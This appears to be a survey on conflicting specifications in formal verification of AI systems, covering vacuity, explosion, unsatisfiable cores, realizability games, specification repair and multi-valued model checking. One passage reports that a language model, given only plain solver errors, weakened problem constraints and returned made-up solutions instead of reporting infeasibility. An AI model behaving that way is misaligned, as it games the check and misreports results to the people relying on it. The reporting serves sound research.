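# Contradictory and Conflicting Specifications in the Formal Verification of AI Systems

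## What is being checked, and what a contradiction does to the check

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, with most of the proof usually carried out by software, to establish that a system behaves as a written specification requires. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use it. Researchers have been trying to extend it to systems that use machine learning, such as self-driving cars. A specification here means the requirements on a system together with its designers' assumptions about its surroundings.

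Requirements for a self-driving car come from traffic law, safety engineers and passengers, and they sometimes conflict. When they do, an ordinary check either rejects every possible system or accepts every one, and an engineer can't tell from the result alone that the specification is at fault. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would remove every contradiction before checking. Others would change the logic, rank the requirements, treat the specification as uncertain, or keep the rules in ordinary language and look for conflicts there. Nearly all of these proposals modify the same basic check.

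*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The verifier returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, an execution of the system that breaks the property. Wing writes the task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E the model M satisfies the property P. For a self-driving car, E covers traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. Writing E down makes the assumptions about the environment explicit, but it doesn't make them true. The proof takes both E and P as given, and engineers may later have to revise either. The proof is also about the model, so its guarantee applies to the physical car only as far as the model is accurate.

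### A car behind a stalled car

Singapore's driving handbooks suggest leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and they prohibit crossing a solid double white line. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out that an autonomous car may have to break one of these rules when it meets a badly parked vehicle beside such a line. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) study a similar problem, in which a car can reach its destination only by breaking a rule of the road. One of their rules is "do not cross solid center lines".

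A driverless car waits behind a stalled car, with a solid centre line beside it. A simplified model of this situation fits in three states.

- In s0 the car's lane is blocked. (Fact: *blocked*.)
- In s1 the car is over the line. (Fact: *cross*.)
- In s2 the car has reached its destination. (Fact: *arrived*.)

The car starts in s0. From there it can wait (s0 to s0) or pull out (s0 to s1). From s1 it passes the stalled car and arrives (s1 to s2), and then it stays put (s2 to s2). States, moves between them, and the facts true in each state make up a transition system, which many papers call a Kripke structure. A path, or run, is an endless sequence of states that starts in the initial state and follows the moves. The definition in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) requires every state to have at least one move out of it, which is why s2 has a loop.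 This requirement also guarantees that every system has at least one run.

This system has two kinds of run. The car either waits forever (s0 s0 s0 …) or waits for a finite number of steps, pulls out, and arrives (s0 … s0 s1 s2 s2 …).

Engineers state rules about runs in temporal logic, and most of what follows needs only two of its operators. G φ ("always φ") holds on a run if φ holds at every position. F φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ holds at one or more positions. F sets no deadline, so "eventually the car arrives" holds even if the car takes ten thousand steps to arrive. Each operator can be defined in terms of the other, since "eventually φ" means the same as "not always not φ".

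The two rules for the stalled-car example are then

- R1, never cross: G ¬*cross*
- R2, eventually arrive: F *arrived*

Waiting forever satisfies R1. Every other run satisfies R2. No run satisfies both, because the only way to s2 leads through s1.

Model checking is an algorithm that explores a transition system and decides whether it has a given property. A system has the property when all of its runs do, so the algorithm searches for a run that doesn't. As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe it, the checker negates the formula and builds an automaton from the result, a machine that reads a sequence of states one at a time and accepts exactly the sequences that violate the requirement. It then runs the automaton and the model in step and looks for an accepting configuration that it can reach and keep returning to. For R2, the violations are the sequences in which the car never arrives.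 Staying in the loop at s0 is one of them, so the check fails and prints "wait forever". For R1, the violations are the sequences that contain a crossing, and the check fails and prints s0 s1 s2 s2 …. The search always finishes on a finite model, and the computation it needs depends on the sizes of the model and the formula.

The model fails R1, but it also fails the opposite requirement, "eventually cross", because the car may wait forever. The model allows both behaviors, and a controller, a policy that picks the next move from what has happened so far, determines which one occurs. A controller that always waits passes R1 but fails R2, while one that pulls out, however late, does the reverse. The check on R1 and R2 together therefore rejects every controller, each time with a counterexample that looks like an ordinary bug. An engineer who trusts the counterexample will make the waiting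 car move, get a new counterexample in which it crosses the line, and fix that by making the car wait.

### Contradictory requirements fail and contradictory assumptions pass

Suppose someone requires both G ¬*cross* and F *cross*. No endless sequence of states satisfies both. Since every system has at least one run, every system fails the check. This is annoying, but it won't lead anyone to approve a car for release.

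Contradictory assumptions have the opposite effect. To check a property P under an assumption A, the checker looks for a run that satisfies A and violates P. If no run satisfies A, the search finds nothing and the checker reports that P holds. Suppose two teams describe the surroundings of the waiting car. One writes that the stalled car never moves, and the other writes that it eventually drives off. If both statements are assumed, the check proves both that the driverless car never hits a pedestrian and that it does hit one. The same happens if an engineer mistakenly lists R1 and R2 themselves as assumptions about how the car drives. Each is sensible and is satisfied by some run, but no run of this model satisfies both, so the check proves every claim about the car.

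In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, a rule called explosion. Here p stands for "the stalled car drives off" and q for any sentence. The assumptions yield both p and ¬p, from which q can be derived in three lines.

1. p is true, so "p or q" is true.
2. p is false.
3. "p or q" is true and p is false, so q is true.

People make each of these steps every day. Paraconsistent logics, including Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, block explosion by giving up one of these steps.

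Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, show that existing tools may offer little protection against contradictory specifications. They specify a variable v as a natural number equal to both 0 and 1, and add the claim that 0 = 1. Most tools for the B method, a system for developing software by proof, report this specification as 100% proven. The tools don't check whether such a v exists until someone writes an implementation. Even a dummy implementation would expose the contradiction. But at some assurance levels the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products, require a formal security policy and no formal implementation, so the contradiction never has to surface. Jaeger and Hardin worry in particular about a malicious developer who notices the flaw and can then prove whatever he likes. They add that no algorithm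 detects inconsistency in general. This is true of the rich logics they discuss, but an algorithm does exist for temporal formulas of the kind used here.

Contradictory assumptions are also hard to spot by reading. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use language models to translate a handbook of mathematical functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. For one formula, about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, one model translated the Lean statement back into English, and another compared the English with the handbook and judged the translation faithful. Only a review of the proof revealed that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other. In response, Mei and Douglas introduced a test that uses explosion. They replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof did not depend on the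 conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory.

### Vacuous success

A check can also pass trivially when the specification contains no contradiction. The standard example is "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which is satisfied by a system in which nobody ever makes a request. *LASA* (2025), which concerns security properties for chips, gives the general pattern: G(p → F q) holds in any model where p never occurs.

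Similarly, the stalled-car model satisfies the rule "whenever an oncoming car is near, eventually give way", or G(*oncoming* → F *yield*), because the model contains no oncoming traffic.

Engineers call this vacuity, and testing for it takes little computation in the simplest cases. They replace the suspect part of the formula with "false", or with "true" if the part is under a negation, and run the check again. Replacing F *yield* with "false" turns the rule into "an oncoming car is never near". The model passes that too, so giving way played no part in the original success. Gurfinkel and Chechik show that vacuity is harder to define when the same part occurs several times in a formula. They also report a 1997 observation by researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous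 pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure is old and concerns hardware, but it comes from practice and helps to explain why vacuity checking became a routine step in commercial model checkers.

That routine is not used everywhere. *Bounded Loops* (2026) examines agent harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent in a loop and decides when its work is done. The "specification" there is often a hand-written command or test suite, and no tool checks whether it can pass without having examined anything. There is some data on formal specifications written by language models. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13,716 machine-written artifacts, each a Rust program with a contract and proof. The contract consists of a precondition on the inputs and a promise about the outputs. If no input can meet the precondition,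 the contract is vacuous, because any program fulfils it. Of the artifacts the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a flag. Only one of those checks looks for vacuous contracts. The others test sample inputs and outputs and compare the contract with a reference, and some flags reflect a failed proof attempt or a faulty reference. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how common vacuous contracts are, but better evidence that the verifier's acceptance is a weak signal.

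Contradictory requirements can pass verification vacuously, when the condition that triggers them never occurs. Jaeger and Hardin mention specifications that contain both "if P then Q" and "if P then not Q". For example, a specification might include both "if the lane is blocked, pull out" and "if the lane is blocked, don't pull out". Any controller satisfies both on a road with no stalled cars, so if the test model is such a road, the contradiction goes unnoticed until a car breaks down. The remedy Jaeger and Hardin cite is to require an additional proof that P can occur.

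### Four kinds of conflict

People use "conflicting specification" for several different troubles, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest case is a set of requirements that directly contradict each other. No model can satisfy both "never cross the line" and "cross the line at some point", so a wider road or a better controller won't help. Someone has to change either the requirements or the logic used to interpret them.

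R1 and R2 are logically consistent, since a car on an open road satisfies both. They conflict only in this model, and adding a move from s0 straight to s2, for a lane wide enough to squeeze past in, would remove the conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that the Singapore rules are likewise compatible where the lane has room for two cars and the one-metre buffer. Finding the conflict therefore requires checking the rules against a model of the road, because comparing them or even testing them for logical consistency will not reveal it. Neither rule is obviously a mistake, and most people would want to keep both and say which gives way when a car breaks down.

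In other cases a good run exists and the car can't be sure of getting it. Relax R1 so that the car may cross the line, but never pull out while an oncoming car is near, and let traffic decide when that is. If a gap appears, the car takes it, and both rules hold. If the traffic never lets up, the car either waits forever or pulls out into it. A specification that no system can guarantee against every behaviour of its surroundings is unrealizable. ("Hostile environment" is the usual phrase, though the traffic needn't intend anything. The guarantee just has to cover the worst case.)

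The natural repair is to assume that gaps occur again and again (GF ¬*oncoming*). A controller that waits for a gap and uses it then satisfies both rules. But every assumption removes runs from the check, and with enough assumptions, a specification that no car can meet becomes one that every car meets vacuously. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report a case where engineers handled this well. Model checking showed that the driving software of Alice, a driverless vehicle that the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge race, could ignore emergency-stop commands. The engineers could verify the properties once they assumed, among other things, that the software eventually receives every command. They then treated that assumption as a requirement and rewrote the software to keep the commands in a queue, because otherwise a "pause" followed immediately by a "run" could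 get lost and the vehicle would not stop.

Finally, nobody is sure what some requirements should be. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans apart from other objects, and they suspect that for some learned components nobody can write one. They advise specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This is surely easier, but even a rule as plain as the one about solid lines can be unclear. Reyes Castro and colleagues say in English that a car must not cross a solid line. Read literally, the formula they print beside this rule forbids only the move from the right lane to the left, so a car can cross back over a solid line without violating it. This may be a bracketing error, or it may be right to let a car on the wrong side of the road return.

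The same doubt applies to the fact *cross* in state s1 of the stalled-car model. Suppose the car has only two wheels over the line. If that counts as crossing, R1 and R2 conflict and every controller fails. If crossing means leaving the lane entirely, s1 loses that label, the run s0 s1 s2 s2 … satisfies both rules, and a controller that pulls out passes. The road and the two formulas are the same in both cases, and the checker cannot determine which reading the legislator intended.

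## Removing contradictions before verification

The best argument for repairing a contradictory specification before checking anything against it is that no software can satisfy it. When the car stops behind a stalled one, its software will either wait or pull out, and no choice of logic lets it do both. Jaeger and Hardin describe a formal specification as standing for a family of possible implementations, from which the developer gradually picks one. For a contradictory specification, that family is empty whatever the checker reports, so the engineer should treat the contradiction as a defect and fix it first.

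Contradictions are also easy to introduce by accident. In the B method, every declared abstract set is finite and non-empty. A developer who forgets this and requires an infinite one has contradicted a hypothesis that appears nowhere in the text. Jaeger and Hardin note that the automatic prover gives no warning of such a contradiction, but is very good at finding it and using it to finish the remaining proofs. They also recall a textbook database of people that isn't strictly contradictory but is just as useless, because nobody can ever be registered. Each new person needs a father and a mother already in the database, which starts out empty.

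### Satisfiability and realizability

A satisfiability checker joins the requirements with "and" and looks for an endless sequence of states that makes the result true. It can use model-checking techniques, with an automaton built from the requirements instead of their negation. If it finds no such sequence, the requirements contradict each other. R1 (never cross) and R2 (eventually arrive) pass this check because they conflict only once engineers add facts about the road.

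A specification is satisfiable if at least one run meets it, even if that run depends on favorable traffic. Realizability is a stricter test, which treats the specification as a game between the system and its environment. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, describe this game for GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic in which solving the game takes far less computation. At each step the environment moves first, for example by sending an oncoming car or leaving a gap, and the system sees the move and responds. The play never ends, and the system wins if the guarantees hold or the environment breaks an assumption. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins every play.

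A program can solve the game for a rule of the form "never reach a bad state" by working backwards. It first marks the bad states. Then it marks every state where the environment can make a move after which all the system's replies lead to marked states, and it repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. If the initial state is marked, the environment wins. Requirements that something must happen again and again need several nested rounds of the same procedure.

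The relaxed version of R1 lets the car cross the line but not pull out while an oncoming car is near. It is satisfiable together with R2, but the environment wins the game by sending an oncoming car at every step. A winning plan for the environment is called a counterstrategy. It is more informative than a counterexample from model checking, which is a single run that refutes a single controller. An engineer working from counterexamples can end up alternating between a car that waits and a car that crosses. The counterstrategy refutes every controller, because a car that waits never arrives and a car that pulls out breaks the traffic rule. The engineer can then stop adjusting the controller and examine the specification.

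### Finding the rules in conflict

Knowing that a long specification is unsatisfiable doesn't help an engineer much without knowing which rules are responsible. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of rules that cannot all hold, but dropping any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) computes such a core by deletion filtering, the simplest known method. Suppose the road is blocked and the specification contains R1, R2 and "never sound the horn".

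1. Take out R1. The rest is satisfiable (the car crosses quietly), so R1 goes back in.
2. Take out R2. The rest is satisfiable (the car waits quietly), so R2 goes back in.
3. Take out the horn rule. The rest is still unsatisfiable, so the horn rule stays out.

The core is R1 and R2. The method needs at most one check per rule.

The equivalent for the game is an unrealizable core, a set of guarantees that no controller can ensure together, though some controller could if any one of them were removed. A specification can have several cores, and repairing it by deleting rules means deleting a hitting set, which contains at least one rule from each core. Suppose the only place to stop at the destination is on a yellow line, where another rule forbids stopping. R2 then conflicts with both R1 and the yellow-line rule, so there are two cores. Deleting R2 breaks both cores with one deletion, while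 deleting the two traffic rules takes two. A tool that minimises the number of deletions will therefore delete R2 and produce a car that obeys every traffic rule but never moves.

Georgescu and colleagues use deletion through hitting sets as their baseline. They found that the program they used to compute the cores sometimes returned cores that weren't minimal. Such a core contains a rule that isn't needed for the contradiction, and the repair may delete it.

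### Boundary conditions

A core lists the rules that conflict but doesn't describe the circumstances in which they do. Goal-oriented requirements engineering, a tradition associated with Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues, looks for the circumstances. It calls them boundary conditions. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, give the formal definition. Let *Dom* be the known facts about the domain and G₁, …, Gₙ the goals. A formula B is a boundary condition if

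- *Dom*, B and all the goals together are unsatisfiable,
- *Dom*, B and the goals become satisfiable once any one goal is dropped, and
- B is not merely the negation of the goals, ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ).

For the stalled car, the goals are R1 and R2. The domain fact is that a blocked car arrives only after crossing, written G(*blocked* → (¬*arrived* W *cross*)). Here W is "weak until", so the car does not arrive until it crosses, and never arrives if it never crosses. Let B be *blocked*, meaning the lane is blocked at the start.

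If the car never crosses, the domain fact implies that it never arrives, which contradicts R2. Removing either goal resolves the conflict, since the car can cross and arrive without R1 or wait without R2. *Blocked* also differs from the negation of the goals, "the car crosses at some point or never arrives". A car that drifts over the line on an empty road satisfies the negation without being blocked. So *blocked* passes all three tests. The definition includes the third test because the negation is always incompatible with the goals, so reporting it would give an engineer no new information.

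The exact wording of B matters. "Eventually blocked" is not a boundary condition here, since the car might reach its destination first and meet the stalled car on the way home. There is also usually more than one boundary condition. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) gives several for the same two goals, and Carvalho and colleagues started with 2 to 38 computed conditions for each of their 25 specifications. Goal-conflict analysis therefore has a separate stage, between finding the conflicts and resolving them, in which engineers rank them by likelihood and severity.

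### Repairing the specification

The natural repair for the stalled car is to forbid crossing unless the lane is blocked. The obvious formula, G(¬*blocked* → ¬*cross*), changes nothing in the three-state model, because *blocked* is true only in s0 and the car is over the line in s1, where the exception no longer applies. A version that works is G(¬*blocked* → X ¬*cross*), where X means "at the next step". It lets the car be over the line if the lane was blocked one step earlier. The run s0 s1 s2 s2 … satisfies this rule and R2, so a controller that pulls out passes. A controller that waits forever still fails, but now because of a real bug in the controller.

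Adding an exception weakens a goal, which means the goal allows more runs than before. The standard example in this literature is a pump in a coal mine. The pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane, so the goals conflict when both conditions hold, which is the counterpart of *blocked*. Earlier manual work had found two repairs. One requires the pump to be on at high water only if there is no methane, and the other requires it to be off in methane only if the water is not high. The repairs have the same logical form, but the first risks a flood and the second an explosion. ACoRe, the tool of Carvalho and colleagues, can generate both, but someone who knows the mine has to choose between them.

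ACoRe searches for repairs by mutating the specification. It swaps operators, replaces parts of formulas and, in two of its four search methods, combines pieces of different candidates. It scores each candidate on its consistency with the domain facts, the share of boundary conditions it resolves, and its similarity to the original in text and behaviour. The two methods that combine candidates found at least one repair for each of the 25 specifications. In 3 of the 8 cases where engineers had published a manual repair, ACoRe produced an equivalent or more general one.

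Without the similarity scores, nothing would count against a specification consisting only of "true". It is consistent with the domain and compatible with every boundary condition, so it passes both logical tests. The test for whether a conflict is resolved, as Carvalho and colleagues print it, also leaves out the domain facts. This is harmless for the pump, whose two goals conflict directly. For the stalled car, however, the test would accept R1 and R2 unchanged as their own repair, because "blocked", "never cross" and "eventually arrive" are compatible without the domain fact that the car has to cross to arrive.

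Engineers can also leave the goals alone and strengthen an assumption. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) automates this. The algorithm computes a counterstrategy, generates assumptions that rule it out, adds one, and checks realizability again. If the environment still wins, the algorithm repeats these steps with the new counterstrategy. For the stalled car, the counterstrategy is endless oncoming traffic, which the assumption "gaps occur again and again" rules out.

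Every controller meets the specification under the assumption "false", so the algorithm filters out candidate assumptions that contradict the specification. The assumption "no oncoming car ever appears" survives the filter because it is consistent with the specification, but it allows a car that never looks before pulling out to pass. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) aims for repairs that keep the controller correct in the widest possible set of environments, which favours the assumption about gaps in traffic. Even the weakest sufficient assumption may not hold where the controller runs. Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may write assumptions to make a controller possible instead of describing its actual environment.

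Georgescu and colleagues start from a record of the environment violating an assumption. They weaken the assumptions until these allow the recorded behavior, then weaken the guarantees if the specification has become unrealizable. They acknowledge that replacing everything with "true" meets their formal definition of a solution. An earlier published repair method did this to part of a specification for an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared connection. The specification assumed that the arbiter is always active and guaranteed that an inactive arbiter grants nobody access. After the arbiter was observed to be inactive, the method replaced both formulas with "true", so the specification no longer depended on whether the arbiter was active. Georgescu and colleagues show that assuming only that the arbiter becomes active again and again is enough to keep all the guarantees.

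They tested the method on five small case studies, ranking repairs by an ordering they defined themselves, which favours stronger guarantees. By this ordering, the method beat deletion in all five. In the mine case study, where the failed assumption was that high water and methane never occur together, deletion led to a pump that either never stops or never starts. For this specification of only six formulas, the new method examined 809 unrealizable and 3,762 realizable candidates and merged the best into a specification that keeps all the original guarantees.

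If the repaired specification keeps both guarantees and is still realizable, it does not cover the situation that prompted the repair, in which high water and methane are present together. No controller can satisfy both "high water, pump on" and "methane, pump off" in that situation, so any run that reaches it must violate the new assumptions, and the guarantees then no longer apply. The repair that Georgescu and colleagues write by hand in the same paper, "pump on if the water is high and there is no methane", does cover it, but their ordering ranks this repair lower because its guarantee is weaker.

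### Repair with language models

Recent work uses a language model to make the repair, guided by a solver's feedback on the errors. Most of this work addresses a different kind of defect, the contradictions and other mistakes that arise when a model translates a problem from English into a formal language.

Sarkar tested whether a minimal core helps. Two models translated 77 scheduling, colouring and similar problems into answer-set programs, a kind of logic program whose solutions a solver can enumerate. Fourteen had no solution, and the right response was to report this. When the solver reported only that it had found no answer, in 11 of the 14 cases the weaker model, DeepSeek-V3.2, edited its program until a solution appeared. For example, when asked to colour four mutually adjacent nodes with three colours so that no neighbours matched, it weakened the rule about neighbours and returned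 a colouring in which two of them matched. When it received the core instead, it made up a solution in only 1 of the 14 cases.

The difference is large, but the core may not explain all of it. The message containing the core also included an instruction to leave the program unchanged if the problem was infeasible. The plain error message offered no such option, and permission to give up may explain much of the difference. The stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, made up no solutions with either message. DeepSeek-V3.2 made up none when it answered directly without a solver, so in this experiment the repair loop with plain error messages caused the made-up solutions that the message with the core then reduced.

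Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, worked at a larger scale, with four models and five benchmarks in logic, constraint solving and planning. Their system, DRAGO, uses fixed programs, rather than the model itself, to check the model's translation for specific faults, such as declaring a different number of objects than the problem text gives. If a constraint program is unsatisfiable, DRAGO deletes blocks of it to locate the conflict, much as in deletion filtering. The language model then proposes a rewrite, which DRAGO keeps only if the weighted count of faults goes down and the rewrite passes further checks.

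This made repair much safer. DRAGO broke 1.3% of the translations that had been correct at the start, compared with 11.8% when a model reviewed its own work. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points over unrepaired translations. In the logic benchmarks with the two commercial models, the fault-finding programs wrongly flagged 42.6% of the correct translations, but the acceptance rule then rejected nearly all the harmful rewrites. Vaccarino and colleagues identify missing constraints as the main blind spot, because a program that lacks one usually runs without errors.

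In neither experiment did a model have to repair requirements that really conflict. Sarkar's 14 infeasible problems contain such requirements, but the model only had to preserve the conflict and report it. Both experiments treat the English text as correct and require the formal version to match it. A faithful translation of conflicting traffic rules will also conflict, so a tool that removes the conflict has mistranslated them. An engineer who gets a core from a machine-written specification therefore first has to find out whether the contradiction came from the model or from the law. The model can fix its own error, but if it removes a contradiction that is in the law, the specification no longer matches the law as written.

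*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports a test with 65 safety questions about a dialysis machine, in which a solver checked a language model's answers and the model could revise the wrong ones. With no feedback, 55.4% of the final answers were correct. Listing the violated requirements raised this to 80.0%, and adding a concrete situation that exposed the error raised it to 98.5%. The test did not involve repairing requirements, but it suggests that a repair tool should supply a situation along with the core, as boundary conditions and counterstrategies do. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a tool that applies this idea to rules for a care robot and a forest-monitoring drone. Users submit traces that show a conflict, and the tool prompts the language model for two different resolutions,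 so a person still has to pick one.

### Deciding too early

Easterbrook and Chechik (2001), in *A Framework for Multi-Valued Reasoning over Inconsistent Viewpoints*, object that removing information until a specification is consistent may force "premature decisions about which information to discard". They are concerned with the early months of a project, when people describe the same system differently and nobody yet knows which differences matter. If a traffic lawyer and a passenger disagree about the solid line in the first week, an engineer who needs a consistent specification that week will delete one of their rules, probably without knowing how often cars break down on that road.

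Defenders of early repair have a good answer to part of this objection. The engineer can record *blocked* as a boundary condition in the first week and leave the conflict open until there are figures on breakdowns. Resolving it needn't discard much either. "Never cross unless the lane was just blocked" keeps the lawyer's rule on every open road and lets the car take the passenger home. The objection is strongest against repair by deletion, which the pump and arbiter examples already give reasons to avoid. Delay is also risky, because if the conflict is still open when someone writes the controller, the programmer will settle it, perhaps without noticing, and leave no record of the decision.

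Removing contradictions first doesn't help an analyst who wants to run checks while the disagreement is still open. Easterbrook and Chechik point out that people can disagree about particular states and moves without affecting the properties that matter for the whole system. The parties could then spend weeks negotiating over a detail that changes no result. Checking each party's description separately isn't a reliable alternative, because each may cover only part of the system. For example, if the lawyer's description leaves out the destination and the passenger's leaves out the line, neither is enough to check whether the car can arrive legally.

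## Keeping each party's view: model checking with many truth values

To check whether the car can arrive legally, an analyst has to merge the lawyer's description with the passenger's. In an ordinary transition system, every fact is either true or false in each state, so the analyst must choose whose version to use wherever the two disagree before running the check. Easterbrook and Chechik avoid this by adding truth values. Their merged model can record that a fact is true for the lawyer and false for the passenger. Their model checker keeps this distinction throughout the calculation, so the result shows for whom the property holds.

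A checker that accepts disagreements can also identify the ones that affect important properties, which is hard to do by reading the descriptions. If a safety property is true for both parties, they don't need to settle their differences to verify it.

### Truth values for two parties

When two people each judge a statement true or false, there are four possible combinations of answers: TT (both say true), TF (only the first does), FT (only the second does) and FF (neither does). One combination is higher than another if changing F's to T's in the second gives the first. TT is therefore at the top and FF at the bottom, with TF and FT between them and neither above the other.

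An ordered set like this is a lattice if any two values have a greatest lower bound (their meet) and a least upper bound (their join). "And" is the meet, and "or" is the join. These definitions give the ordinary truth tables when the only values are F and T. With four values, they give the same result as working out each person's answer separately and writing the two answers side by side.

Easterbrook and Chechik give an example in which x has the value TF and y has the value FT. Suppose one witness reports that the left lane is blocked and the right lane is clear, and another reports the reverse. They disagree about each lane, but "the left lane or the right lane is blocked" is true for both, because the least upper bound of TF and FT is TT. A smaller logic with the values T, M ("maybe") and F represents every disagreement as M. Both statements about the lanes are then M. The least upper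 bound of M and M is M, so "x or y" is also M, and the result no longer shows that the witnesses agree on it.

The smaller logic is still useful because the number of combinations of answers grows quickly. Three people who each answer true or false need eight values, and two people who may also answer "don't know" need nine. Easterbrook and Chechik therefore let the analyst choose a logic for each merge, including ones that record only how a majority voted.

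Each logic also needs a negation. They require one that satisfies three conditions:

- ¬¬a = a
- if a ≤ b, then ¬b ≤ ¬a
- ¬(a ∧ b) = ¬a ∨ ¬b, and ¬(a ∨ b) = ¬a ∧ ¬b.

This is a De Morgan negation. A distributive lattice with such a negation is called quasi-boolean, where distributive means that a ∧ (b ∨ c) always equals (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c). In a quasi-boolean lattice, "a and not a" need not be false, and "a or not a" need not be true. In the three-valued logic, for example, M is its own negation, so "M and not M" is M.

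In the four-valued lattice, the negation of TT has to be FF. Huth and Pradhan show in *Lifting assertion and consistency checkers from single to multiple viewpoints* that there are exactly two ways to negate the middle values, TF and FT. If each is its own negation, the result is Belnap's logic, in which "a and not a" can have a value above false. Easterbrook and Chechik instead make each the negation of the other. This is the natural choice for recording who said what, since a witness who calls a statement true should call its negation false.

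With that choice, "TF and not TF" is the greatest lower bound of TF and FT, which is FF. In the same way, "a and not a" is FF for every value, and "a or not a" is always TT. Chechik, Easterbrook and Petrovykh, in *Model-Checking Over Multi-Valued Logics*, therefore classify this logic as a Boolean algebra, so it obeys every law of classical propositional logic, including explosion. Here two people hold different views, each of them consistent, so there is no contradiction to contain, although Easterbrook and Chechik present their framework as an application of paraconsistent logic. If the lawyer alone assumed both that the stalled car never moves and that it eventually drives off, a check would still prove everything in her half of the answer.

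Keeping the classical laws also helps with conditional rules. In model checking, "if a then b" usually means "not a, or b". Li, Droste and Lei (2012), in *Model Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Multi-Valued Systems*, point out that in many-valued logics this formula can be less than true even when b is at least as true as a. Suppose the rule is "if the lane is blocked, the car may cross", and one witness thinks that the lane is blocked and that crossing is allowed, while the other thinks both claims are false. Each of them accepts the rule. The four-valued logic gives "not TF, or TF", which is TT, but the three-valued logic gives "not M, or M", which is only M. For logics where this happens, Li and colleagues define "if a then b" separately, so that it is true whenever a ≤ b.

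### Merging state machines

Easterbrook and Chechik call their framework XBel. Each party's description is a transition system in which both facts and moves take values from a chosen lattice. If a move from s0 to s1 has the value TF, only the first party believes the car can make it. The parties may also disagree about where the system starts, so a model can have several initial states.

To merge two descriptions, the analyst makes three decisions.

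1. A signature map lists which states and facts in the two descriptions are the same thing under different names. The lawyer's "vehicle obstructing carriageway" and the passenger's "stuck" might both become *blocked*.
2. A value map turns each pair of answers into one value of the merged logic. T from the lawyer and F from the passenger become TF, for example.
3. The value map also has to cover gaps, such as a move into a state that only one party has described. The simplest policy accepts the answer of whoever has one.

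The checker, XChek, takes the merged model and a property in an extension of CTL. CTL formulas put A ("on every path") or E ("on some path") before a temporal operator, so AG φ means that φ always holds, and EF φ means that the system can reach a state where φ holds. Chechik and colleagues define the two "next step" operators, from which the others are built, as follows, where R(s, t) is the value of the move from state s to state t and φ(t) is the value of φ in t.

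- EX φ in state s is the join, over all states t, of R(s, t) ∧ φ(t).
- AX φ in state s is the meet, over all states t, of ¬R(s, t) ∨ φ(t).

If only the first party believes a move exists, and the move leads to a state where φ is TT, it contributes TF to EX φ. For a formula such as EF φ, XChek first gives each state the value φ has there, then keeps updating these values from the states one move ahead until nothing changes. The values can only rise and the lattice is finite, so the procedure stops. XChek then returns the property's value in each initial state.

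Easterbrook and Chechik try this on a telephone that receives calls. They have two descriptions of the feature, each with four states (idle, ringing, connected and dial tone). In the tolerant version, a person can put the receiver down during an incoming call without losing the connection. In the strict version, putting it down always disconnects the call. The descriptions disagree about two moves and about whether the phone counts as connected while it rings. XChek gave these results for the merged model:

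- "If you are connected, you can hang up" holds in both versions.
- "Hanging up always disconnects you" holds only in the strict version.
- "A connection does not start until you pick up the phone" also holds only in the strict version.
- "If no caller is selected, you cannot be connected" holds in both, although the tolerant description has no variable for the caller. The merge borrowed that variable from the strict description.

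The disagreement about hanging up was there from the start. The disagreement about when a connection begins is more useful because it shows that "connected" means different things in the two descriptions. Easterbrook and Chechik note that the tolerant version's meaning wouldn't work with typical billing systems.

They then merged the combined model with a third description, for making calls, and kept only the tolerant behaviour for receiving them. The two properties about hanging up and picking up hold in the calling feature alone and fail in the tolerant receiving feature. For the merged model, XChek returned false for both parties instead of true for one and false for the other, so adding the receiving feature had broken the calling feature. It also returned false for a new property, that a phone making a call can't ring before it has returned to idle. This property can't be expressed in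 either description alone. Easterbrook and Chechik suspect that the merge should have kept "connected as caller" and "connected as callee" as separate states.

This small demonstration was adapted from an earlier paper and involved no real stakeholders. It shows that a merged check can expose a clash of definitions and an unwanted interaction between features. It is much weaker evidence for the premise that many disagreements do not matter, because Easterbrook and Chechik chose both the disagreements and the properties.

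### One ordinary check for each party

In *Model Checking with Multi-Valued Logics*, Bruns and Godefroid reduce a many-valued check to a set of ordinary checks, one for each join-irreducible element of the lattice, so no special model checker is needed. A join-irreducible element is a value above the bottom that is not the "or" of two other values. In the four-valued lattice, these are TF and FT, while TT is excluded because it equals "TF or FT".

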